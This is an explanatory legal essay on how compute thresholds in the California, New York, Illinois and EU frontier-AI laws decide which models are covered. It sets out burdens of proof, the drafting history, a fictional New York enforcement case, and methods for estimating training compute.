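# Which AI systems fall under a safety statute, and who must prove it

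## What a dispute over coverage is about

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety statutes that apply only to the most capable artificial intelligence models and the companies that develop them. The European Union's AI Act is much broader, banning some uses of AI and regulating others as high-risk, but one part of it sets special rules for the most capable models. Legislators mostly defined these models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the three American states call a model a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, while the EU AI Act's similar category, the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, starts at 10^25. A model that meets the definition is "covered", and its developer has duties such as publishing information about the model's safety and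 reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

The American definitions cover only foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that people can use them for many tasks. This includes the model behind ChatGPT but not a program that only reads chest X-rays. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. The state definitions also count operations on whole numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Machines that together perform 10^19 operations a second perform about 8 × 10^25 in 93 days.

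Suppose that in 2027 a company with $2 billion in annual revenue finishes that 93-day run and releases the model in New York. Before the run, the company had an older model write millions of worked solutions to math problems and put some of them into the training data. The state's attorney general estimates that the older model's work took 3 × 10^25 operations, adds this to the main run for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, and sues the company for not publishing a safety framework. The company replies that training took 8 × 10^25 operations, so its model is not a frontier model and it never had a duty to publish anything.

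### Law, fact and application

The case is fictional, but it contains three disagreements that a court would have to pull apart.

The parties disagree about what the definition means. New York's count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or material modification by the developer, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a guide to the state's statute. Whether "training" also includes writing the training data is a question of law, which no one can settle from log files. An answer from the state's highest court would bind every other developer in New York.

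They may also disagree about what happened, a question of fact that concerns only one model. The attorney general's 3 × 10^25 is an outsider's estimate, and the company's own records might show that the older model performed only 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The total would then be 9.5 × 10^25, and the company would fall outside the statute even if the attorney general were right about the law.

Now suppose the judge has ruled that writing training data counts, and both sides accept the figure of 3 × 10^25. The company kept a third of the solutions and discarded the rest. If only the kept third counts, the total is 9 × 10^25; if all of the older model's work counts, it is 1.1 × 10^26. Lawyers call this a question of application, meaning whether settled facts meet a settled definition. The line between application and law is blurry here, since a good advocate could recast the argument about discarded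 solutions as one about what "training" means. Advocates have a reason to try, because the label affects who answers the question and how closely a higher court will check the answer, which is called the standard of review.

In an ordinary American civil suit the differences look roughly like this:

| Question | In the fictional case | Who usually answers first | If the two sides come out even | How an appeal court checks it |
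|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Does writing training data count? | The judge | The judge must still pick a reading | Afresh |
| Fact | Was it 1.5 or 3 × 10^25 operations? | A jury, or a judge sitting alone | The side with the burden of persuasion loses | With restraint, correcting only clear mistakes |
| Application | Do the discarded solutions count? | Whoever found the facts, following the judge's reading of the law | Usually the same side loses | Afresh or with restraint, depending on how legal the question is |

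The reasons for the split are practical. A judge or jury that heard the engineers testify can better assess whether their numbers are believable than an appeal court working from a transcript. The trial judge has no such advantage in interpreting a statute, and if courts read it differently, developers would have no single rule to follow.

Real disputes are often about just one of the three. In 2010 the US Department of Energy issued a rule that treated motors between 0.25 and 3 horsepower as "small electric motors" under an energy-efficiency statute. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to be small. This argument was about the meaning of "small", so measuring a motor's power could not have settled it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives this example. The paper was written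 soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill.

When a statute sets a numerical threshold, applying it to a model usually takes little more than addition. Looser wording requires more judgment. One draft of SB 1047, for example, covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a model trained using 10^26 operations in 2024. Two engineers could agree on what that phrase means and on every relevant test score, and still disagree about whether a given model fits it.

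### Burdens, presumptions and the agency's view

The party with the burden of persuasion must convince the decision-maker of a fact, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the attorney general bears the burden and the judge finds the two operation counts equally believable, the company wins. Questions of law carry no such burden, because a judge must decide what a statute means even if the arguments on each side are equally strong.

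The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be. In most civil cases it is "more likely than not". A judge who sees a 60 per cent chance that the older model performed more than 2 × 10^25 operations, enough to put the total over the threshold, must find that it did. Under the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", the same judge would have to find that the attorney general had failed to prove it.

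The burden of production, which is lighter, is the duty to present enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider a fact at all. If the company claims that it threw away two thirds of the solutions, the judge may disregard the claim until the company produces some record of it. The two burdens can rest on different parties, which matters a good deal for AI training because the developer holds nearly all the records and the state may bear the burden of persuasion.

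A presumption is a rule that treats one fact as proven once another has been proven, and it is rebuttable if the other side may disprove the presumed fact. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have the "high-impact capabilities" that make it a systemic risk, but the developer may try to show that it does not.

The remaining two terms concern agencies. Delegation is a grant of power from the legislature to an agency, for instance to define a term. The final version of SB 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency set the compute threshold from 2027. SB 53, which California did enact, delegates less. According to McGuireWoods (2025), the state's Department of Technology reviews the law each year and recommends updates. These recommendations don't change anyone's duties unless the legislature acts on them.

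Deference is the weight a court gives to an agency's reading of a statute or to its findings of fact. In the motor case, the court upheld the rule because it found the statute ambiguous and the Department of Energy's reading reasonable, applying a doctrine that the Supreme Court has since abandoned. Deference can therefore decide a dispute over coverage even where the judge, reading the statute alone, might have preferred the company's view.

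### Who decides first

Under the state statutes, each developer decides for itself whether its model is covered. National Law Review advises companies to write a "coverage memorandum" recording how they classified the model, what they assumed about computing, how much revenue their affiliates earned, what connects them to New York and which exceptions apply. A developer of sufficient size that concludes it is covered must register with the state by 1 January 2027. If it concludes that it is not covered, it does not register, and its decision stands until somebody challenges it.

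In California, only the attorney general may bring an enforcement action, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Neither California's act nor New York's lets private parties sue over violations. The New York attorney general, who announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026, can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those penalties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. California's civil penalties are also limited to large frontier developers, according to National Law Review. A penalty therefore depends on a second definition, based on revenue rather than computing. The most likely defendant in a dispute over coverage is a high-revenue company with a model near the computing threshold, since a small developer faces no such penalty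 and the largest models are probably too far above the threshold to be worth arguing about.

In New York, a separate provision allows a penalty of $1,000 a day for certain failures to file, "after notice and hearing", the usual wording for a proceeding inside an agency. If the state used it against a company that never registered, an agency official might rule on coverage before any judge did. How this would work is unclear. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that the state may take enforcement action over failure to register, and that a spokesperson declined to give details.

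SB 1047 would have relied even more on self-classification. Part of its final definition depended on the cost of training "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A court would presumably have asked whether the developer's estimate was reasonable, which is an easier test to pass than whether it was correct.

Under designation, an agency first decides that a named model, service or company is covered, and a developer who disagrees must challenge the decision. The European Commission did this on 31 August 2026 when it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a statute about online platforms. OpenAI supplied the facts, reporting about 159 million monthly EU users for its search function against a threshold of 45 million, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. The Commission applied the statute to those facts, reasoning that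 a chatbot that also searches the web is a "hybrid service" and so qualifies as a search engine, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. OpenAI then had four months to comply. The EU AI Act similarly lets the Commission decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category.

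The choice of route changes the parties' positions in court. After a designation, the developer sues, and the court reviews the agency's existing decision and its reasons. In an enforcement action, the developer is the defendant, and the court may be the first body to consider coverage. A designated company knows its obligations and deadlines, whereas a company that classifies itself wrongly may learn of its mistake from a demand for penalties.

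An agency that designates models as covered needs information that their developers hold. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes their subjects as safety, security, transparency and copyright. The requests are evidence that the office is willing to demand documents, but not that anyone is disputing whether a model is covered.

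### No known ruling on a model's coverage

As of 4 December 2026, no court ruling on whether a particular model falls under a frontier-AI statute had appeared in news reports or legal commentary, though there may be an unreported one. Much of the reason is that the laws are so new. California's act has been in force only since January 2026, New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027, and the EU has had enforcement powers for only four months.

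Companies have challenged related statutes in court, but on grounds other than coverage. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction, finding that the law probably did not violate the First Amendment (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the appeal judges also seemed sceptical of xAI at a hearing in November. In Colorado, xAI and the attorney general agreed to an order that paused enforcement of the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, and legislators replaced the law soon afterwards, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*. A company that challenges a law this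 way ordinarily has to accept that the law applies to it, so such suits tend not to address coverage. Advocacy groups also sued five AI companies in November, in what ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes as an attempt to halt further development, but that suit has not yet produced a ruling on coverage.

In the California case, xAI argued that its datasets were trade secrets, and the judge accepted that datasets could be. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that xAI had not carried its burden at that stage because it offered "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry instead of showing how its own data differed from its competitors'. A developer that had to prove its model falls below a threshold could lose in the same way if it described how companies usually train models but produced no records of its own training run.

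Without a ruling on coverage, we have to rely on less direct evidence. The wording of the statutes, which binds everyone, establishes that reinforcement learning counts in New York but leaves room for argument about whether generating training data does. Measurements of training runs can show whether an outsider could tell 9.5 × 10^25 operations from 1.1 × 10^26, and so how often the burden of persuasion would decide a case, but not which operations a legislature meant to include.

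Agency practice shows how officials apply a definition before a court has ruled on it. The ChatGPT designation is a useful example, although it arose under a different statute, OpenAI supplied the user numbers itself, and a court could still disagree. Judgments under other statutes are closer to the missing precedent, because in them a court had to apply a contested definition to an actual product. How far they apply here depends on how similar the statutes are and whether the doctrine behind the judgments survives, which it did not in the motor case. Scholars and advocates have also argued about who should bear the burden of proof. Their arguments may well influence the first judge who has no precedent to follow, but they cannot establish what the law already is.

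## What the definitions say and leave open

The definition that would decide the fictional New York case is two sentences long, and California and Illinois use nearly the same wording. The first sentence sets the threshold for a foundation model at more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The second provides that the count "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". Neither sentence mentions training data generated by an older model, abandoned runs, or operations performed by a different company. A court filling these gaps will look at the surrounding words and probably at the many earlier drafts.

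### From the executive order to the statutes

The figure of 10^26 appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the order had two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The broad one required training on broad data, at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), usefulness in many contexts, and high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make chemical weapons. A model that somebody could easily modify to perform that well also qualified. The other definition applied only until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on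 biological sequences. Even after the SB 1047 veto in 2024, the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, at most half the general threshold.

Under the draft of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024, a model could qualify by either its number of training operations or its expected performance. The performance test was meant to catch later models that did more with less computing. The State Assembly replaced it with a training cost above $100 million and required a model to meet both the operations and cost tests. The cost test would instead exclude some later models, since a training run of 10^26 operations would fall outside the definition once it cost $100 million or less. The final bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

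The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) returns to a threshold based only on the number of training operations, but limits it to foundation models, which must be trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. A protein-design model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore probably outside SB 53, whereas SB 1047 applied to any "artificial intelligence model" that was large and expensive enough.

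SB 53 separately defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold.

New York's current text, in the State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeats both definitions almost word for word. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York universities. It also defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which has no equivalent in SB 53's list of definitions.

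Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill (the text as it left the chamber where it began) is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It has the same two sentences about frontier models and New York's definition of "person", but it defines the developer more briefly, as someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using computing power above the threshold. It omits the words "has used, or intends to use". If the enacted version kept this shorter definition, Illinois could differ from California on two of the points below.

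### A threshold that decides and a threshold that presumes

In the three states, a foundation model is a frontier model if and only if its operation count exceeds 10^26. The classification doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is or how well it performs. A developer that concedes both the count and the "foundation model" label therefore has no grounds to dispute that its model is a frontier model.

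The consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 51* places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3, as adopted in 2024, defines such capabilities as those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. A model that passes 10^25 operations is only presumed to have such capabilities.

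A model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations can still be covered if it performs as well as the leading models. One trained with 3 × 10^25 is presumed to be covered, but its provider can accept the count and use a procedure in the Act to argue that the model is not that capable. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls the European threshold "sufficient, but not necessary", which is right only if the provider has not rebutted the presumption.

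When the Commission decides for itself, the amount of computation used in training is one of seven criteria it considers under Annex XIII of the Act. Others include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, results on benchmarks (standardised tests), and the number of registered users. The units of computation also differ slightly, because the EU counts only floating-point operations while the states also count integer (whole-number) operations. A developer that used integer arithmetic for part of its training could therefore have a higher total under state law than under EU law.

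| Measure | Computing threshold | Other conditions | Who may change the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, stopgap test (rescinded) | Over 10^26; over 10^23 for mainly biological data | None for general-purpose models | Department of Commerce, while the order stood |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Over 10^26; at least 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Cost over $100 million; over $10 million for fine-tuning | A state agency could have reset the operation counts from 2027, but not the costs |
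| SB 53, California | Over 10^26 | Foundation model | Legislature, on recommendations from the Department of Technology |
| RAISE Act as first passed, New York | Over 10^26 | Cost over $100 million; separate rule for distilled models | Legislature |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York | Over 10^26 | Foundation model with a link to New York | Legislature; a state office may write implementing rules |
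| SB 315, Illinois (engrossed text) | Over 10^26 | Foundation model | Legislature, on recommendations from a state agency |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 raises a presumption | High-impact capabilities, or a Commission decision | Commission, by delegated act |

A delegated act lets the Commission amend the parts of a statute that the EU's legislators have authorized it to change. Under Article 51, the Commission must use this power when the thresholds no longer reflect the state of the art. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies its safety duties to systems whose training compute exceeds an amount set by presidential decree rather than in the statute.

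### What a definition can measure

The Institute for Law & AI's paper sorts the possible elements of a definition into five kinds, and the parties would have something different to dispute under each.

Technical inputs, such as training compute, parameters and data, are the easiest to verify, and a developer can estimate them before training starts. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Better algorithms can make compute a less reliable measure of capability even if the law stays the same.

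A definition based on capabilities avoids that problem, but opposing experts are likely to dispute whether a model meets it, because good benchmarks for general-purpose models are hard to build. Nobody can run those benchmarks until the model exists, so the definition works poorly for duties that begin during training. Risk is even closer than capabilities to what legislators care about, but it is harder to measure. The broad definition in Executive Order 14110 combined capabilities and risk by covering models with high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk.

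The paper's fourth kind, which it calls "epistemic," separates models that regulators understand from models they do not. The precedent is the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which a chemical is "new" if it is missing from a list the Environmental Protection Agency keeps. Under a similar rule for AI, a model would leave the category once officials understood it well enough, though someone would have to decide when that was. The last kind is deployment context, meaning who uses a model and how many users it has. The EU treats the number of users as one factor among several, and according to the paper, deployment context probably could not serve as a definition on its own.

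The state statutes define the model by an input. The $500 million revenue test fits none of the five kinds because it describes the company. Legislators seem to have used it to spare small firms, which is a sensible aim, but it means two companies with identical models can have different duties.

### What the deleted drafts can prove

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 16 July 2025, describes a version of the bill that would have given the attorney general control over the definition of "large developer". Until 2027 the term would have covered anyone who had trained, or started training, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. From then on the attorney general would have defined it by regulation, but could not have included poorly resourced developers, or those well behind the frontier, without a new statute.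 This power had been removed by 11 September. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal among the changes made "to address opposition concerns".

From the deletion of the attorney general's power to rewrite the definition, a court could safely infer that California's attorney general may not move the threshold. If the state sued over a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations because it performs as well as a frontier model, the suit would very likely fail, particularly as the enacted text lets the Department of Technology only recommend changes. But the deletion doesn't affect which operations count as training, because any plaintiff may argue in court about what the existing definition means without having the power to rewrite it. Nor does the deletion show that legislators distrusted the attorney general's reading of the words they kept. Opponents of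 the bill may have disliked a threshold that could change every year.

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by the number of theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, so the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, and eventually the measure itself became useless. An agency can usually make such revisions faster than a legislature can. California has left them to its legislature, which is slower but more predictable.

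Under the July bill, a company that qualified as a large developer owed duties for its foundation models generally, including small ones. The September changes also excluded models below the threshold. A company with one model far above 10^26 now has reason to dispute the count for any other model near the threshold, which would have gained it little under the July version.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a "compute cost" above $100 million. A second clause covered models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer trains a smaller model (the student) on a larger one (the teacher) or on its outputs to give the student similar abilities. A student of a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

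Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that her first signature was conditional on a deal with lawmakers to amend the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments repealed and replaced the whole article. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the new article as conforming to California's law on which models are covered.

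Without the cost test, a developer can no longer escape the statute by showing that its 10^26 operations were cheap. It also loses the benefit of the old wording, under which the developer itself "reasonably assessed" the cost. The old test looked only at the cost of the "final training run", and the word "final" never limited the count of operations. Its removal therefore doesn't show that lawmakers meant to count operations from earlier, failed runs, although the attorney general might argue that it does.

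The deletion of the distillation clause is harder to interpret. A company would say that lawmakers considered distilled models, covered them, and then changed their minds. The attorney general would answer that lawmakers replaced the entire article to match California's and may not have considered distillation when they did. Both could be true. A court can infer from the deletion that a student model is no longer covered merely because its teacher is. The deletion does not settle whether some of the teacher's operations count towards the student's own 10^26, a question that did not need an answer under the old clause.

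### Fine-tuning another company's model

Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights. Company B, with revenue of $2 billion, downloads the model and adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

The attorney general's best argument begins with the statute's list of what counts toward the threshold. The list includes "the original training run" without specifying whose, and it includes later modifications to "a preceding foundation model", which need not be the developer's own. On any other reading, neither company is responsible for this model under the statute, because A stayed under the threshold and B's share is smaller than A's. Two companies could then avoid the statute by splitting the work. SB 53 also requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

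B can accept all of that and still deny that it is a frontier developer. The definition of a developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used", and B used 2 × 10^25 operations. B can also point out that SB 1047 had a rule for fine-tuning, with a minimum size and cost, that legislators did not carry into SB 53. Without any minimum, a student who spent $50 fine-tuning a published frontier model would become a frontier developer and have to write a transparency report. The attorney general could reply that the student risks no civil penalty, because only large frontier developers do. The result would still be odd under an act whose findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

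B seems to have the stronger argument in California, because it relies on words in the definition, while the attorney general relies mostly on consequences. Illinois's definition may lack those words, which would weaken B's position. New York's has them, but the statute also defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert." If A and B had planned the work together, they might be such a group, and therefore a single person that used all 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Merely downloading a model that anyone may download would hardly count as acting in concert.

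### Synthetic data and a distilled model's teacher

Synthetic data is training material that a model produced, like the worked solutions in the fictional case. The two sides' arguments about synthetic data are more evenly matched.

The state can point to the words "shall include", which introduce a minimum, not a complete list. The main question therefore remains how much computing the developer used to train the model. The statutes also help the state by expressly counting reinforcement learning, in which a model typically writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. Much of the computing goes into writing the attempts. It would be strange to count solutions written during reinforcement learning but ignore similar solutions written a month earlier.

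The company can point to the definition of a "model weight" as a parameter that is "adjusted through training", which implies that training is the process of adjusting weights. Every item in the statutory list adjusts the weights of the model in question, whereas using an older model to write solutions adjusts no weights. The company would also object that the count has no clear stopping point. If the computing used to make the data counts, so might the computing used to filter the web pages and to train the older model. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. An open-ended count has none of these qualities. Those instructions concern future definitions, but they are some evidence of what legislators valued.

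A judge could compromise by counting only the work that produced data used in the final training set, but that would reopen the dispute over the discarded solutions.

Distillation raises the same problem with higher stakes. If all the operations that trained the teacher counted, nearly every student of a frontier model would be covered, including students that cost less than the $5 million minimum in New York's repealed clause. A court is unlikely to read the current text more broadly than the clause lawmakers repealed. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill had instead put a $5 million minimum in the definition of a large developer, so lawmakers had evidently considered exempting cheap models.

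A more modest claim is that the operations the teacher used to produce outputs for the student should count. If the developer stored those outputs beforehand, this is the same dispute as the one over synthetic data. But some developers run the teacher alongside the student and use its predictions to correct the student at each step. These operations then take place inside the student's own training run, and it is hard to see why a count of "computing for the original training run" should exclude them.

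### Abandoned runs and runs that have only begun

If a company uses 4 × 10^25 operations on a training run that fails, then starts again from scratch and finishes a model with another 8 × 10^25, it has used 1.2 × 10^26 in all. The attorney general could argue that the failed run counts because engineers learned from it and the successful model depended on what they learned. The company could reply, more convincingly, that the statutes count the computing that trained the finished model, and that the failed run contributed nothing to that model's weights.

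The company's argument is weaker when it restarts a run partway through. Training runs sometimes become unstable, and engineers then go back to a saved copy from, say, ten days before. The operations from those ten days don't directly contribute to the final weights either, but they were part of what the company itself would describe as a single run. The state therefore has a good argument for counting them. Developers near the threshold would benefit from recording restarts carefully.

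A company can also become a frontier developer before a training run produces anything. If it starts a run that it plans to take to 3 × 10^26 operations, it meets the definition in California and New York on the first day, because it has "initiated the training" and "intends to use" enough computing power. Budgets, machine reservations and training schedules would be the natural evidence of intent. If the company cancels the run at 4 × 10^25 operations, it would argue that it is no longer a frontier developer, because it has not used the required computing power and no longer intends to. The attorney general would reply that the act of starting was complete on the first day and that a change of plan cannot undo it. The present tense of "intends" favours the company from the date of cancellation, but it would not excuse an earlier breach of duty.

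The definitions also leave unclear when training starts. Developers usually train many small models to choose settings for the main run. A company would date the start from the main run's first adjustment of weights, and the text does not clearly support an earlier date.

The two definitions do not quite match. One says a frontier model "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so an unfinished model at 9 × 10^25 is arguably not yet a frontier model, and an accident involving it would not be reportable. But the other definition's phrase "initiated the training of a frontier model" makes sense only if a model can count as a frontier model while it is still being trained. The state's reading gives both phrases effect, which courts tend to prefer. It would also cover the period when an unfinished model might cause trouble inside the company.

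### Whose revenue counts

An affiliate's revenue counts towards the $500 million test. An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. None of the three state texts defines "control".

Control is clear when one company owns all of another, but harder to establish when it owns only part. Suppose a laboratory has $60 million in revenue, and a cloud company with revenue in the billions holds 40 per cent of its shares, appoints two of its seven directors, supplies all its machines, and has a contractual right to veto large training runs. The laboratory would argue that control means the power to direct a company's affairs, which a shareholder whom the others can outvote does not have. It could add that "through one or more intermediaries" refers to chains of ownership, not commercial influence. The attorney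 general would argue that a partner that can stop the laboratory from training a frontier model controls the one activity that the statute regulates, even if it has no say over salaries or office leases. The outcome would depend heavily on the contract, which the state might not see until it had sued.

The statutes count revenue from "the preceding calendar year" but don't specify which year it precedes. The natural reading is that it precedes the year in which the duty falls due. On that reading, a developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027 would not count as large when it released a model in December 2027, but would have to publish a safety framework in January 2028.

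Under New York's original bill, if a developer sold a frontier model with all its intellectual property rights, the buyer became the large developer. The current text has no such rule and defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a model or begun to, so a buyer that has never trained a frontier model could argue that it has no duties under the law. Yet lawmakers plainly expected sales, because a large developer must renew its disclosure statement "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred".

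### Who could fill the gaps

New York's amended act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and authorises it to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". A rule stating that the compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards the threshold would be a plausible use of that power. A rule lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^25 would contradict the statute, which instead directs the office to recommend such changes in an annual report from 2028. Many possible rules fall between these two, and one that counted the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher would probably be challenged in court.

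No California agency has a comparable power under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations, but only to designate federal reporting rules that developers can follow instead of the state's. The two states' wording on training is almost identical, but a New York official may settle its meaning by rule before anyone sues. In California, the meaning would most likely remain unsettled until the attorney general brings a case.

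## Measuring whether a model crosses the threshold

After a court decides which operations count as training, someone still has to determine how many there were. Engineers usually estimate the total from either the model's design or the machines that trained it. The two methods can give different answers about whether a model close to a threshold crosses it.

### The two methods

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so two operations. Engineers call this the forward pass. In training, a backward pass follows, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic. Training therefore costs about six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, gives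 the resulting formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network on each token, and Epoch AI counts only the active parameters for these models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU threshold. An official who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was far above the threshold.

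The formula fits reinforcement learning badly. Generating a token of an attempt takes a forward pass, which uses two operations per parameter, and training on that token takes six more. A developer that trains on every attempt uses eight operations per parameter for each token generated, while one that trains on a quarter of them uses three and a half on average.

The second method starts from the hardware:

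training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak speed that the chips reach. In large runs it is always well below 100 per cent, because chips have to wait for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts the usual range at 30 to 50 per cent. When a developer has published enough about a model's design, Epoch AI prefers the first method, because outsiders using the second usually have to guess the utilisation.

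### A run that could fall on either side

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days. Each chip has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, so at full speed the chips would perform 2.56 × 10^26 operations in total. The company has trained a frontier model under the state statutes if utilisation is above 39 per cent. At 40 per cent the total is 1.03 × 10^26, and at 35 per cent it is 0.90 × 10^26. A one-day outage not already reflected in the 40 per cent average would bring that run back under the threshold.

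Outsiders can learn a good deal about such a run, but not its utilisation. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track the power capacity of data centres, and a journalist might find out when the company rented the chips. The cloud provider's invoices would show how many chips the company used and for how long, and the provider may have records of power use, which are a rough guide to utilisation. The number of tokens the model processed each second would establish utilisation, but that figure is probably only in the company's own logs.

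Those logs may be incomplete. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not necessarily track the exact compute they use in training, and that reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several sites because the machines need to exchange updates less often. If a company spread this training across different cloud providers, none of them would have a full record.

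Even with complete logs, a company could dispute what counts as an operation. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and an addition together as one instruction. Epoch AI counts this as two operations, to match how chip makers normally report peak speeds. A company could argue that it is only one, which would halve its total. The argument is weak, because the estimates that made 10^26 a meaningful number count two operations, but the state definitions don't expressly rule it out.

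Repeated work is a more serious difficulty. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. In the example, the hardware method could then give 1.03 × 10^26 while the formula gives 0.77 × 10^26, without either side making a mistake. The attorney general would argue, correctly, that the chips performed the extra operations while training the model. The company would reply that it could have avoided them by buying more memory.

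The precision of the numbers used in training also affects the compute estimate, because chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers reported the chip and the training time but not the precision, which leaves the estimate uncertain by a factor of up to four.

### How the Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding, answer many of these questions for the EU threshold. All operations count equally, whatever their precision. As a general rule, a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission applies the rule to particular activities as follows:

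| What the computing was for | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the model's weights, including in fine-tuning | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including data the developer discarded |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training existing models whose weights the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Training the teacher of a distilled model | No |
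| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that grades attempts | No |
| Testing that does not improve the model | No |
| Research, or failed experiments, from which only the engineers learned | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed the discarded samples to find the ones it kept. Under that rule, the company in the fictional New York case would have to count the solutions it threw away. A New York judge could find the reasoning persuasive but could not simply adopt the rule, because the preamble to the AI Act lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities to include and New York's statute has no such wording.

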